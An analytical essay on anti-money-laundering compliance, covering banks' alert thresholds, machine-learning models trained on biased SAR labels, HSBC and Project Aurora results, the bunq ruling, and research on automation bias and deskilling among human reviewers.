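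One likely reason is that the people who run the tests can't hire investigators. At U.S. Bank, the AML staff produced the results, but executives who had other uses for the money decided on staffing. The results were also abstract. Executives can't tell from "an estimated 1,200 missed reports" which customers or crimes were involved, and the bank can't find out without doing the reviews it is trying to avoid. It would have to pay for those reviews from this year's budget, while a fine might not come for ten years, if it came at all.

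A bank could make its results harder to ignore by deciding in advance how it will respond to them. It could commit in writing to lowering the threshold whenever more than, say, 2% of a sample deserves a report, and send every result to the board and the regulator. Executives could still refuse to pay for the extra reviews, but they would be breaking a written rule, and the board and the regulator would know.

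### Whether cheaper review would remove the motive

If banks set thresholds too high because reviews are expensive, cheaper reviews should solve much of the problem, and language model agents might provide them. Reviewing the band of 40,000 alerts costs $2 million a year at $50 per review. If each review cost 50 cents, the total would fall to $20,000, and a bank would have little financial reason to leave the alerts unread.

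U.S. Bank's records support this view. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept its caps because they let it employ fewer people, and an employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the bank worked was "based solely on staffing levels." The bank's executives might not have objected to reading every alert if it had cost almost nothing. Cheaper review would also make lookbacks cheaper, so a bank that discovered an old mistake would have less reason to delay correcting it.

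But the same bank, which had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, also avoided expenses that were trivial for its size. From 2008 the OCC pressed it to have its monitoring software independently validated. Instead, the employee who managed the software wrote the validations himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that an outside review would cost "tens of thousands" at a minimum, and that until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one, "you are sufficient." An independent reviewer might also have objected to the caps, which would have cost the bank much more than the review.

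U.S. Bank plausibly had something to hide only because it had capped its alerts to save on staff. If review had been cheap from the beginning, the bank would probably have had no caps and no reason to fear an independent reviewer. Cost is a less plausible root of the problem at Merrill, which could have found more reportable activity with the same staff by choosing different groups to investigate.

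Reviewing an alert is also only the first expense. An alert that looks suspicious needs a full investigation, and the bank may have to file a report, answer questions from the police or close a profitable account. Suppose cheap software reviews all 40,000 alerts in the band each year and passes 5% of them to staff. At three hours each, those 2,000 cases would take 6,000 hours, which is enough work for three to four full-time investigators. A bank that doesn't want to hire them can tell the software to pass on only 2%. That creates a new threshold between the software and the staff, which the bank has the same reason to set too high.

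A bank with a fixed compliance budget could use the savings to lower its thresholds and examine more alerts, or it could examine the same number with fewer people. TD kept its budget flat while its profits grew, and a bank with similar priorities would probably cut staff. Regulators could influence the choice by asking for the results of below-threshold tests and by being less willing to accept cost as an excuse once review is cheaper.

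Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that compliance officers see the Bank of America case as a warning about what can happen without strong in-house investigators and proper oversight of monitoring technology. Cheaper reviews would make it easier to give those investigators more of the alerts that banks now leave unread, but wouldn't give them any more power to overrule an executive who prefers not to know what the alerts contain.

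## Machine learning models trained on past compliance decisions

A bank with more alerts than its staff can review can train a machine learning model on its past decisions to predict which alerts its investigators would report, and have them read those first. Several institutions have apparently saved a lot of work this way. But the past decisions came from the same rules and hurried reviews that the model is supposed to improve on, so the training data contains few examples of what the bank missed.

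### Ranking alerts, replacing rules and tracing networks

In the most cautious use of machine learning, the rules still produce the alerts, and a model scores each one. The bank reviews the high-scoring alerts first and may close the low-scoring ones unread. This saves time, but the model never examines customers the rules did not flag.

A bank can instead drop the rules and have a model score every account. Google Cloud (2023) launched AML AI, which gives each customer a risk score "as an alternative to rules-based transaction alerting." Such a model can in principle find laundering that no rule covers.

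Other models look for groups of linked accounts. Suppose the drug dealer spreads his cash over ten shops, and each shop deposits too little to trigger a rule and then pays the same company. Each account looks ordinary by itself. A graph neural network treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. It describes each account with a list of numbers, then updates those numbers using the lists for the accounts it pays or receives money from. After one round of updates, the company's numbers reflect all ten shops, and after a second, each shop's numbers reflect the other nine.

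Banks can combine these methods. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes running a network model after a conservative set of rules. The model calculates network features for every account, adds the sender's and receiver's features to each transaction, and feeds the result into an ordinary prediction model. Because it runs second, the network model can sort only the transactions that the rules pass on.

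### How a model learns from old reports

Most of these models are supervised, which means they learn from examples with known answers, called labels. A bank seldom finds out who was guilty of laundering, so the usual label is whether it filed a SAR.

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) shows this most clearly. Two of its five authors worked at DNB, Norway's largest bank, which supplied the data. The researchers labeled a transaction 1 if the bank had reported it to the authorities and 0 if not. They described each transaction with about 1,100 numbers, which covered the customers' age groups and nationalities, the sums they had moved in the previous two months, and how often their earlier transactions had led to alerts or reports.

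The model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts transactions by a few conditions, such as whether the sender has recently deposited more than a certain amount of cash, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. The output is a probability *p* that the bank would report the transaction. Training adjusts the trees to reduce a penalty, added up over all the examples, where *y* is the label:

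> penalty = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

For a reported transaction, the loss is 0.11 if the model predicts 0.9 and 2.30 if it predicts 0.1, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. But if an investigator wrongly closed an alert on a real launderer, the label is 0, and the formula penalizes the model for correctly predicting a high probability. Jullum and colleagues accepted this, arguing that a bank's task is to identify suspicious transactions and that whether a report leads to a lawsuit is in principle not relevant to it. This fairly describes the bank's legal duty, but with these labels, the model's accuracy measures how well it agrees with the bank's investigators.

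The researchers had 28,167 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 available for training, 603 of which the bank had reported. To compare several versions of the model on equal terms, they trained each on 13,782 transactions. They tested the versions on 4,967 transactions from the next six months, 147 of which the bank had reported. Testing on a later period was a good choice because a working model has to judge transactions that happen after its training.

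Under the existing system, staff had checked 2,557 of the test transactions to find those 147. If they had followed the model's ranking, they would have found 95% of them in about 1,565 checks, or 80% in about 1,010. The researchers calculated that these were reductions of 36% and 51% from the number of checks staff would have needed to find the same shares by skipping alerts at random. The larger reduction would have meant missing 29 of the bank's 147 reports, which a bank with a legal duty to report could hardly accept. The smaller one would have meant missing about seven.

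Jullum and colleagues also found that closed alerts are valuable training data. Many earlier studies had left them out and trained models only on reported cases and ordinary customers. When the researchers did the same, the chance that their model ranked a random reported transaction above a random unreported alert fell from 82% to 71%. Guessing would give 50%. A bank that keeps poor records of the alerts it closes will therefore struggle to train a model to sort them.

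The test could not show whether the model finds new laundering. Half of the unreported transactions were ordinary payments that nobody had investigated, and the researchers counted all of them as legitimate. If the model had correctly flagged one of these payments as laundering, the test would have recorded a false alarm.

The researchers set a target of detecting 80% of suspicious transactions, counting only those that the bank had already reported, and measured the work needed to reach it. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, nevertheless says that the model "detected 80% of suspicious cases."

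Jullum later supervised Fredrik Johannessen's master's thesis, which also used DNB's transactions, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Data-driven anti-money laundering*. In 2025 the two published a network model, a different type of model from the one in Jullum's paper five years earlier. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering in insurance, lists both papers among those that predict reports instead of confirmed crime.

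### Laundering that never gets a label

Suppose 500 of a bank's customers launder money by splitting up cash deposits and another 500 do it with false invoices. The bank's rules focus on cash, so they flag 60% of the cash launderers but only 2% of the invoice launderers. Analysts report 70% of the launderers they see. The bank then trains a model to filter these alerts and sets it to keep 95% of the cases that analysts reported.

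| | Split cash deposits | False invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the rules | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Reported, and so labeled as suspicious | 210 | 7 | 217 |
| Kept by the model | about 199 | about 7 | about 206 |
| True recall | 40% | 1% | 21% |

The bank measures a recall of 95% because it can see only the 217 labeled cases, of which the model misses 11. The rules and the analysts had already missed another 783, so the true figure is about 21%. The test measures the filter accurately but provides almost no information about how well the bank detects laundering.

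The model could even discard all seven invoice cases, keep the 210 cash cases, and score 97%. Analysts would then report no invoice launderers the next year, and the bank would retrain the model without any examples of them. If half of the cash launderers noticed and switched to invoices, the bank's reports would fall from 210 to 105 and its true recall to about 10%. Its measured recall would stay as high as before, so managers might conclude that there was less laundering.

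Replacing the rules with a trained model helps less than expected if the labels stay the same. Training data covering every account would include 7 invoice launderers labeled suspicious and 493 labeled innocent. Even if only launderers behaved this way, a perfectly trained model would give such an account a 1.4% chance of deserving a report. It would give a cash launderer's account a 42% chance. These are correct estimates of how often the bank reports each kind of customer.

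This example is somewhat pessimistic because invoice launderers may resemble cash launderers in other ways, such as how quickly they move money on. The model would then find some of them without having seen many examples. A bank could also use an unsupervised model, which needs no labels and flags activity unlike the rest. However, it would also flag legitimate customers whose activity is unusual, such as people who have just inherited a house.

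*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) built a similar bias into a computer simulation. Only 14.5% of its criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme received one about half as often as standard versions. The paper cautions that its ranking of models therefore reflects biased labels. Because the payments are simulated, the researcher knows how many labels are missing, unlike a bank working with real payments.

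Labels can also wrongly mark legitimate activity as suspicious. *AMLgentex* (2025), which generates artificial data for testing such models, accounts for investigators who are tired of false alarms and flag a transaction out of caution. If a bank files many of these defensive reports, its model learns to find more customers like the ones it reported needlessly. When analysts report those customers too, the model appears highly accurate.

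The same thing can happen to groups of customers. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) points out that a bank may flag some groups more often than others partly because of behavior it treats as a legitimate sign of risk. But past reports alone can't show whether a group launders more money or whether analysts suspect it more readily. The Norwegian model used nationality directly. It also used earlier alerts, so a customer whom the old rules had flagged unfairly could score higher as a result.

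### HSBC's two to four times

HSBC has published the best-known results from a model in daily use. It developed the system with Google and piloted it in 2021. An HSBC speaker told AML Intelligence (2025) that it is now the bank's core detection platform across all its transactional banking. Google Cloud announced that HSBC could detect "two to four times more true positive risk" with over 60% fewer alerts. According to a footnote, the increase is in the number of SARs filed. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* describes the same increase as "two to four times more financial crime," which a count of SARs can't establish.

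The most detailed account comes from an HSBC executive, May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*. The bank compared the 12 months after the system went live with the 12 months before. It adjusted for seasonal effects and left out the first month because a backlog might have distorted the numbers. The gain was about twofold in commercial banking and almost fourfold in retail.

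If alerts fall by 60%, the number of reports per alert rises fivefold when reports double and tenfold when they quadruple. Google says about 2% of alerts usually lead to a SAR, so a bank that started there would end up at 10 to 20%. Google sells the product and HSBC helped to design it, so both have an interest in a good result. But HSBC has kept the system for years, and a model that wasted its investigators' time would have been costly to keep, so the saving in work is probably real.

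The comparison is weaker evidence of better detection. HSBC had no similar group of customers who stayed on the old rules, so a rise in fraud or a change in its reporting policy would also have looked like an improvement. Investigators with fewer alerts have more time for each, and may find grounds for suspicion they would once have missed. That would be a real benefit of the lighter workload, not of the model's ability to spot new crimes. Neither company's account gives the overlap between the two systems. If the rules led to 1,000 reports and the model led to 2,000, the 2,000 might include nearly all of the old 1,000 or only half.

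### Project Aurora

Researchers can easily calculate recall when they create the laundering cases. For *Project Aurora* (2023), an arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, created artificial payments between people and businesses in several countries and planted laundering schemes among them. Its partner was Lucinity, an Icelandic company that sells AI software, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data, tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*.

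The project compared a set of rules with four machine learning models, testing each with data from a single institution, a whole country and all the countries together. With one institution's data, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine learning models found more than twice as many. A graph neural network with data from every country found about 80%. Most of the supervised models also produced fewer false positives than the single-institution rules, about 40% fewer with one institution's data and about 75% fewer with national data.

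Much of this improvement came from the wider data. Even the rules became more efficient when they covered a whole country. A bank that buys a graph neural network still lacks its competitors' payment records, which privacy law makes hard to obtain. The project tried to encrypt all the data so that institutions could share it safely, but the encrypted files were too large to work with, so it had to combine several weaker protections.

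The 80% also depends on conditions that no bank has. The researchers trained the models on correct labels, because they knew which accounts they had made criminal. They also assumed that laundering methods stay the same over time, but real launderers change theirs to avoid detection. The schemes they planted ran through many accounts and institutions, which suits a network model. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), which tests another network method, warns that adding particular patterns to an existing data set can bias the results.

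BIS concluded that trials with real data were essential. In July 2025, it announced a second phase of the project to run them and invited case studies for a workshop that October, according to BIS's *Project Aurora*.

### Tests since 2025

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on one of the few recent tests on live cases. The test used a model to look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass money along. The model ran for one month in a working anti-money-laundering department with three analysts, which had previously used five rule-based reports to find likely offenders.

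| | Rule-based reports | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | over 89% |
| Confirmed alerts (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alarms (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

The model doubled the number of confirmed alerts and cut false alarms by more than half, so its higher yield didn't come simply from flagging fewer people. The five reports it was compared with already had a yield of 61%, many times the 2 to 10% that Redhead's interviewees gave for ordinary alerts, presumably because the reports had such a narrow purpose. The result may not apply to laundering in general, and the trial lasted only a month. The analysts also received a language model's written explanation of each alert, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

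*Beyond Defensive Reporting*, the insurance study, tried to improve the labels. Confirmed laundering cases were extremely rare in the insurer's data, so the researchers also trained their models on related fraud cases, which improved detection. Insurers have good reason to investigate fraud because they lose money to it. But the laundering cases in the data already involved suspected fraud and denied payouts, so the models had little chance to learn about launderers who pay their premiums and never make a false claim. The researchers caution that better SAR filing "does not necessarily reduce financial crime."

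Few studies use real bank records, because banks can seldom share them. The FCA's *Research Note* attributes this to legal and privacy constraints, and describes a project to create artificial data from real UK accounts with laundering scenarios added. *KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a co-author from the Postal Savings Bank of China, but its laundering tests still use Bitcoin transactions and an artificial data set instead of bank records.

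Reviews of this research can make progress look larger than it is. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) compares a model that had "false positives below 3%" with rules that had more than 95%. The 95% is the share of alerts that are false, while the 3% appears to be the share of legitimate activity that is flagged, so these two numbers alone don't show any improvement.

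### The bunq ruling

In 2022, a Dutch court considered whether a bank could rely on data analysis to decide what to expect of its customers. Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose of each customer relationship. The online bank bunq did not ask new personal customers about this, but assigned them a "regular user profile" that it had created with data analysis and artificial intelligence. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives the example of a customer aged 18 to 60 who makes up to 150 payments a month and holds at most €10,000. If a student's balance suddenly rose to €30,000, bunq would ask questions.

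The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, objected. It argued that bunq was making an assumption about its customers instead of finding out about them, and that a bank can't tell what is unusual for a particular person if it gives everyone the same profile. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its methods, and bunq went to court.

On October 18, 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, sided with bunq on the profile. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* explains that the law does not prescribe how a bank must establish the purpose of a relationship, and that the tribunal held that a reasoned assumption could be enough to assess a customer's risk. For the same reason, the tribunal rejected the claim that bunq could not monitor its personal customers properly. Vixio's *'A Historic Day'*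 reports that the tribunal found that bunq had explained in detail how its method worked and that the central bank had not proved it unlawful.

bunq did not win on everything. The tribunal agreed that it had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds failures to establish who ultimately owned some of its business customers.

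The tribunal had to decide whether the central bank had proved a breach of the law, so it did not need to know how many money launderers the profile caught or missed. Its ruling gave Dutch banks some freedom to choose their methods, but left them responsible for what happens when a customer departs from the profile. The tribunal did not rule that software may close alerts without human involvement.

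bunq later got into trouble over exactly that. In May 2025, the central bank fined it €2.6 million for failing to follow up properly on warning signs about four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). bunq also could not show why it had reported some transactions and not others with similar characteristics. A model trained on such decisions would get opposite labels for nearly identical behavior. bunq appealed in November 2025.

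### What European supervisors found

In a July 2025 press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering*, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national supervisors, announced that over half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved misused compliance software. The underlying figures, in EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025), give a share of institutions rather than of failures. In 2023 and 2024, supervisors identified 277 material weaknesses linked to such software, and these affected more than half of the institutions in the database, so a bank with ten weaknesses would count toward that half even if only one involved software.

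The database covers institutions where supervisors had already found serious problems, so it doesn't show how often the software fails in general. It also covers much more than machine learning, including products that verify identities and screen for sanctions. The finding is better evidence of the mistakes institutions make with software they have bought. The EBA also surveyed the national authorities, and 52 replied. Of these, 55% saw a significant risk in outsourcing and 46% in automation without adequate safeguards, while 36% thought institutions lacked the skills to use the products well. About a third saw significant risks from institutions that hadn't tested their software adequately or couldn't demonstrate that it worked.

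Nearly a third also worried that many institutions rely on the same few products. If several banks use one vendor's model with the same settings, a launderer who gets past it at one bank can probably get past it at the others.

### Measuring what a model misses

Machine learning has improved the ranking of alerts and reduced the work of review, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The Norwegian study, HSBC and the money-mule trial all measured success against the institution's own decisions. That standard is reasonable for a model that ranks alerts, which is meant to produce the same reports with less work, but poor for a model that replaces the rules, because a bank replaces its rules partly to find the criminals they missed.

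*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) calculates, using assumed transaction volumes, that its model would cut review work to about a thousandth of what a rule-based system requires. The paper acknowledges that the model's benefit is "not 'finding most laundering'" but picking out the few alerts most likely to be laundering.

A bank can measure part of what its model misses by continuing to review some of the alerts that the model would close. Suppose the model closes 20,000 alerts a year and passes on others that lead to 900 reports. The bank mixes a random sample of 1,000 closed alerts into the investigators' ordinary queue, and investigators report five. Each sampled alert represents 20 closed ones, so the model probably misses about 100 reports a year and catches roughly 90% of the reports that the alerts would have produced. The estimate is rough because it rests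 on only five cases. The bank can also add those cases to the training data, counting each one 20 times, so that the next model has some examples of what the current one gets wrong.

This sample still leaves out every customer whom the rules never flagged. For those, the bank needs information from outside its compliance department. You et al. used 309 court judgments to look for new signs of laundering to include in their model. Court cases cover only people who were caught, but some of them will have got past their bank's rules, and their accounts would give a model examples that are missing from the bank's own reports.

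## What automation does to analysts' skill and attention

Every test of what a bank's software misses depends on people. Investigators review samples of below-threshold cases or alerts a model would close, and any suspicious case they fail to recognize is counted as innocent. If working alongside software makes investigators worse at recognizing these cases, the bank's screening will weaken and the tests will be less likely to reveal it.

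Nobody appears to have measured how automation affects bank analysts' skill and attention. The nearest evidence comes from studies of radiologists, doctors who perform colonoscopies, accountants, and students looking for letters on a screen. That evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill.

### Four effects that look the same in the records

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine takes over part of it. Suppose an investigator used to trace money from account to account by hand, until her bank bought software that draws the network for her. Three years later the software is down, and she can't work out where a grocer's cash goes after it leaves his shop. A colleague who joined after the bank bought the software can't do it either, but he hasn't been deskilled, because he never had a chance to learn how.

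Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, the software might recommend closing the second grocer's alert because groceries handle a lot of cash, and the reviewer might agree even though the file shows that the shop buys very little stock. He would have noticed this if he had started without the recommendation. People can also overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer sees a low risk score and never opens the file. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes this error from following bad advice.

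Alert fatigue works almost the other way around, because the software gives a correct warning and the reviewer ignores it. She has closed 60 false alarms since the morning, and she closes the second grocer's alert after a glance because it looks like the rest.

Whatever the cause, the bank's records would show an alert closed without a report. To find the cause, the bank would have to test its staff on cases with known answers.

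| Effect | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The same investigators work without the software, before it arrives and some years later | They do worse the second time |
| Never learning the skill | Investigators with equal experience, some trained with the software and some without, all work without it | Those trained with it do worse |
| Automation bias | The same investigators judge similar cases with no recommendation and with a wrong one | They catch the cases alone but miss them when the advice is wrong |
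| Alert fatigue | The same investigators meet similar cases early and late in a long run of false alarms | They catch the early ones and miss the late ones |

The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the system's recommendation would help a reviewer with automation bias, but would not help one who never learned to trace money.

### What is known about AML analysts

No published study appears to have tested AML analysts' skill before and after a bank automated part of their work. Researchers have studied banks from the inside, but to answer other questions. Demetis followed a UK bank over a long period to see how it could profile laundering better. The political scientist Esmé Bosma spent three months observing a major Dutch bank to learn how people and technology together produce judgments about risk, according to India Education Diary's *University of Amsterdam*. Fieldwork like hers can show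 how analysts use a risk score, but it can't show how skilled they were before they had the score.

AML specialists' accounts suggest that a lot of their work consists of following procedure. In online polls, just over half said their organization's policy influenced the quality of a risk decision more than anything else. Specialists with up to ten years' experience most often judged an assessment by whether it complied with regulations, while those with more experience most often looked at compliance with internal policy. Perhaps years in the job teach people to trust the procedure, or perhaps those who disliked it left. The respondents were volunteers from professional groups on LinkedIn, and the polls didn't ask how software had changed their work.

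Turnover also makes deskilling harder to detect. A department that keeps losing people to better-paying competitors, as U.S. Bank's did, becomes less skilled even if those who stay keep their skills, so a bank would have to track individuals rather than the team's average.

Regulators have found gaps in expertise, as the OCC did at American Express, but their findings do not show whether the staff lost the skills or never had them.

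Individual mistakes in enforcement cases are a little more informative. The American Express analyst who closed a correct sanctions alert in 2018 can't have been deferring to the software, which had flagged the account. True matches are so rare in sanctions screening that a habit of closing alerts seems a more likely explanation, though poor training could also explain it. FX News Group's *AML in the age of AI*, an opinion article, argues that high volumes often make human review cursory, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements.

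### Missing what rarely appears

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs later analyzed a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

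Psychologists explain such misses by separating two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying that a target is there. Both can be calculated from the hit rate *H*, which is another name for recall, and the false-positive rate *F*:

> sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
>
> criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

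Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose an investigator reports 84% of the suspicious cases she sees and 16% of the innocent ones. Her sensitivity, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is 2. Her criterion, which measures how much evidence she wants before reporting a case, is 0. A year later, she reports 58% of the suspicious cases and 3.6% of the innocent ones. Her sensitivity is still 2, but her criterion has risen to 0.8. She now misses 42% of the suspicious cases instead of 16% because she wants more evidence, not because she has been deskilled, which would have lowered her sensitivity.

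The rarity effect is mostly of this kind, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Experience offers little protection, since radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

Suspicious cases are rare enough among AML alerts to fall well within the range where these experiments find an effect. If 2 to 10% of alerts lead to a report, investigators see suspicious cases about as rarely as many participants saw targets. But the tasks differ a lot, because finding a shape on a screen takes seconds, while investigators have to work out where a customer's money came from.

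Feedback is another difference, and it could reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rarity made people reluctant to report a target only if the experimenter told them whether their answers were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder examples as targets when clear ones became rare. An AML investigator seldom learns whether a customer was guilty, so she might start to find ordinary accounts suspicious, and the resulting reports would be hard to distinguish from defensive ones. But if her supervisor approves nearly every alert she closes, that feedback may teach her to keep closing them.

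Better software can make the rarity effect weaker or stronger, depending on what the bank asks people to do. If a model removes false alarms, as HSBC's appears to have done, suspicious cases make up a larger share of what investigators see, so they should miss fewer of them. But if the software decides and a person looks for its mistakes, every improvement makes those mistakes rarer. A reviewer who checks 40 closed alerts a day will see, on average, two mistakes a day if the software is wrong 5% of the time, but only one every five working weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

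### Doctors who worked without AI again

The most discussed measurement of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

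Zhou is mainly concerned that the patients in the two periods may have differed. Those examined without AI in the second period may not have been chosen at random, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which makes the result more striking, because men have more adenomas and the change should have raised the detection rate.

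The workload may be a bigger problem. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), similarly argues that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practice that part less and direct their attention elsewhere. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study only to generate hypotheses.

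A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis with more examinations. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

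| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69, so the Norwegian data make a drop that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

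Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline during use might disappear once doctors stop using the software. Banks are more like the Polish clinics, because an investigator may use a tool for most alerts but work without it on a new product or during an outage. She could handle those cases less well even if her skill would return after a few weeks without the tool.

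These studies make it doubtful that automation causes lasting deskilling within months, but they provide little evidence about an investigator who relies on software for ten years. A bank that repeated the Polish study with SARs could learn that its investigators had started to report fewer customers, but it would have no equivalent of a pathologist to confirm what they had found.

### Accountants who could no longer do the procedure

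Accountants at one firm lost skill more slowly, over years of relying on automated software. When the firm replaced it with a less automated program, they found they could no longer carry out one of their own accounting processes, according to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), describes the old program, which managed fixed assets, such as equipment, and produced the reports on them.

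Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a vicious circle. The software worked well, so the accountants relied on it and became complacent. They paid less attention to what it did, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its output less carefully. As their understanding faded, they had to rely on the software more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." Managers became complacent too, and no one may notice the loss while the software keeps running.

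Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. The manager may have been right on both counts. Years of faster work could outweigh one difficult transition, and a truly obsolete skill need not be preserved. But this skill mattered because the accountants were still responsible for the result.

This single case shows how such a loss can happen, but not how often. In one respect it probably applies to AML better than colonoscopy does, because accountants and investigators both reason from records. But the accountants discovered their problem when they couldn't produce what the firm needed. An investigator who has forgotten how to trace money can still close an alert, and the closed alert will look like any other. A bank might change its software several times without noticing that its staff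 had lost this skill.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is easier to study than deskilling, because an experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation and see who follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the tool's design and how accountable the user is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several medical experiments that give a sense of how large the bias can be.

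In one experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The gap may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since the radiologists might have misrated some of those 12 mammograms without any advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

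A smaller study avoids the first of these problems because it includes unaided readings. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. When the AI was on but did not mark those cancers, the figure fell to 39%. An investigator reviewing a customer whom the software has scored as low risk is in a similar position.

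In the experiment most similar to checking a language model's work, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reviewed six written cases. Half received a model's ordinary suggestions. The other half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but the course didn't fully protect them from being misled.

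A reviewer can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomized trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. If a bank paired investigators with a model that was better than they were, some of the investigators' corrections would presumably make the result worse.

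Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in AML increasingly depends on recognizing when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. The medical results suggest that even specialists find this difficult. It may be harder in AML, because a radiologist can look again at the marked spot, while an investigator who doubts a summary of a customer's business may have to repeat the investigation.

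In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Banks' existing reviews probably have this problem already, since a second-level investigator often starts with the first reviewer's opinion.

### The case for removing clerical work

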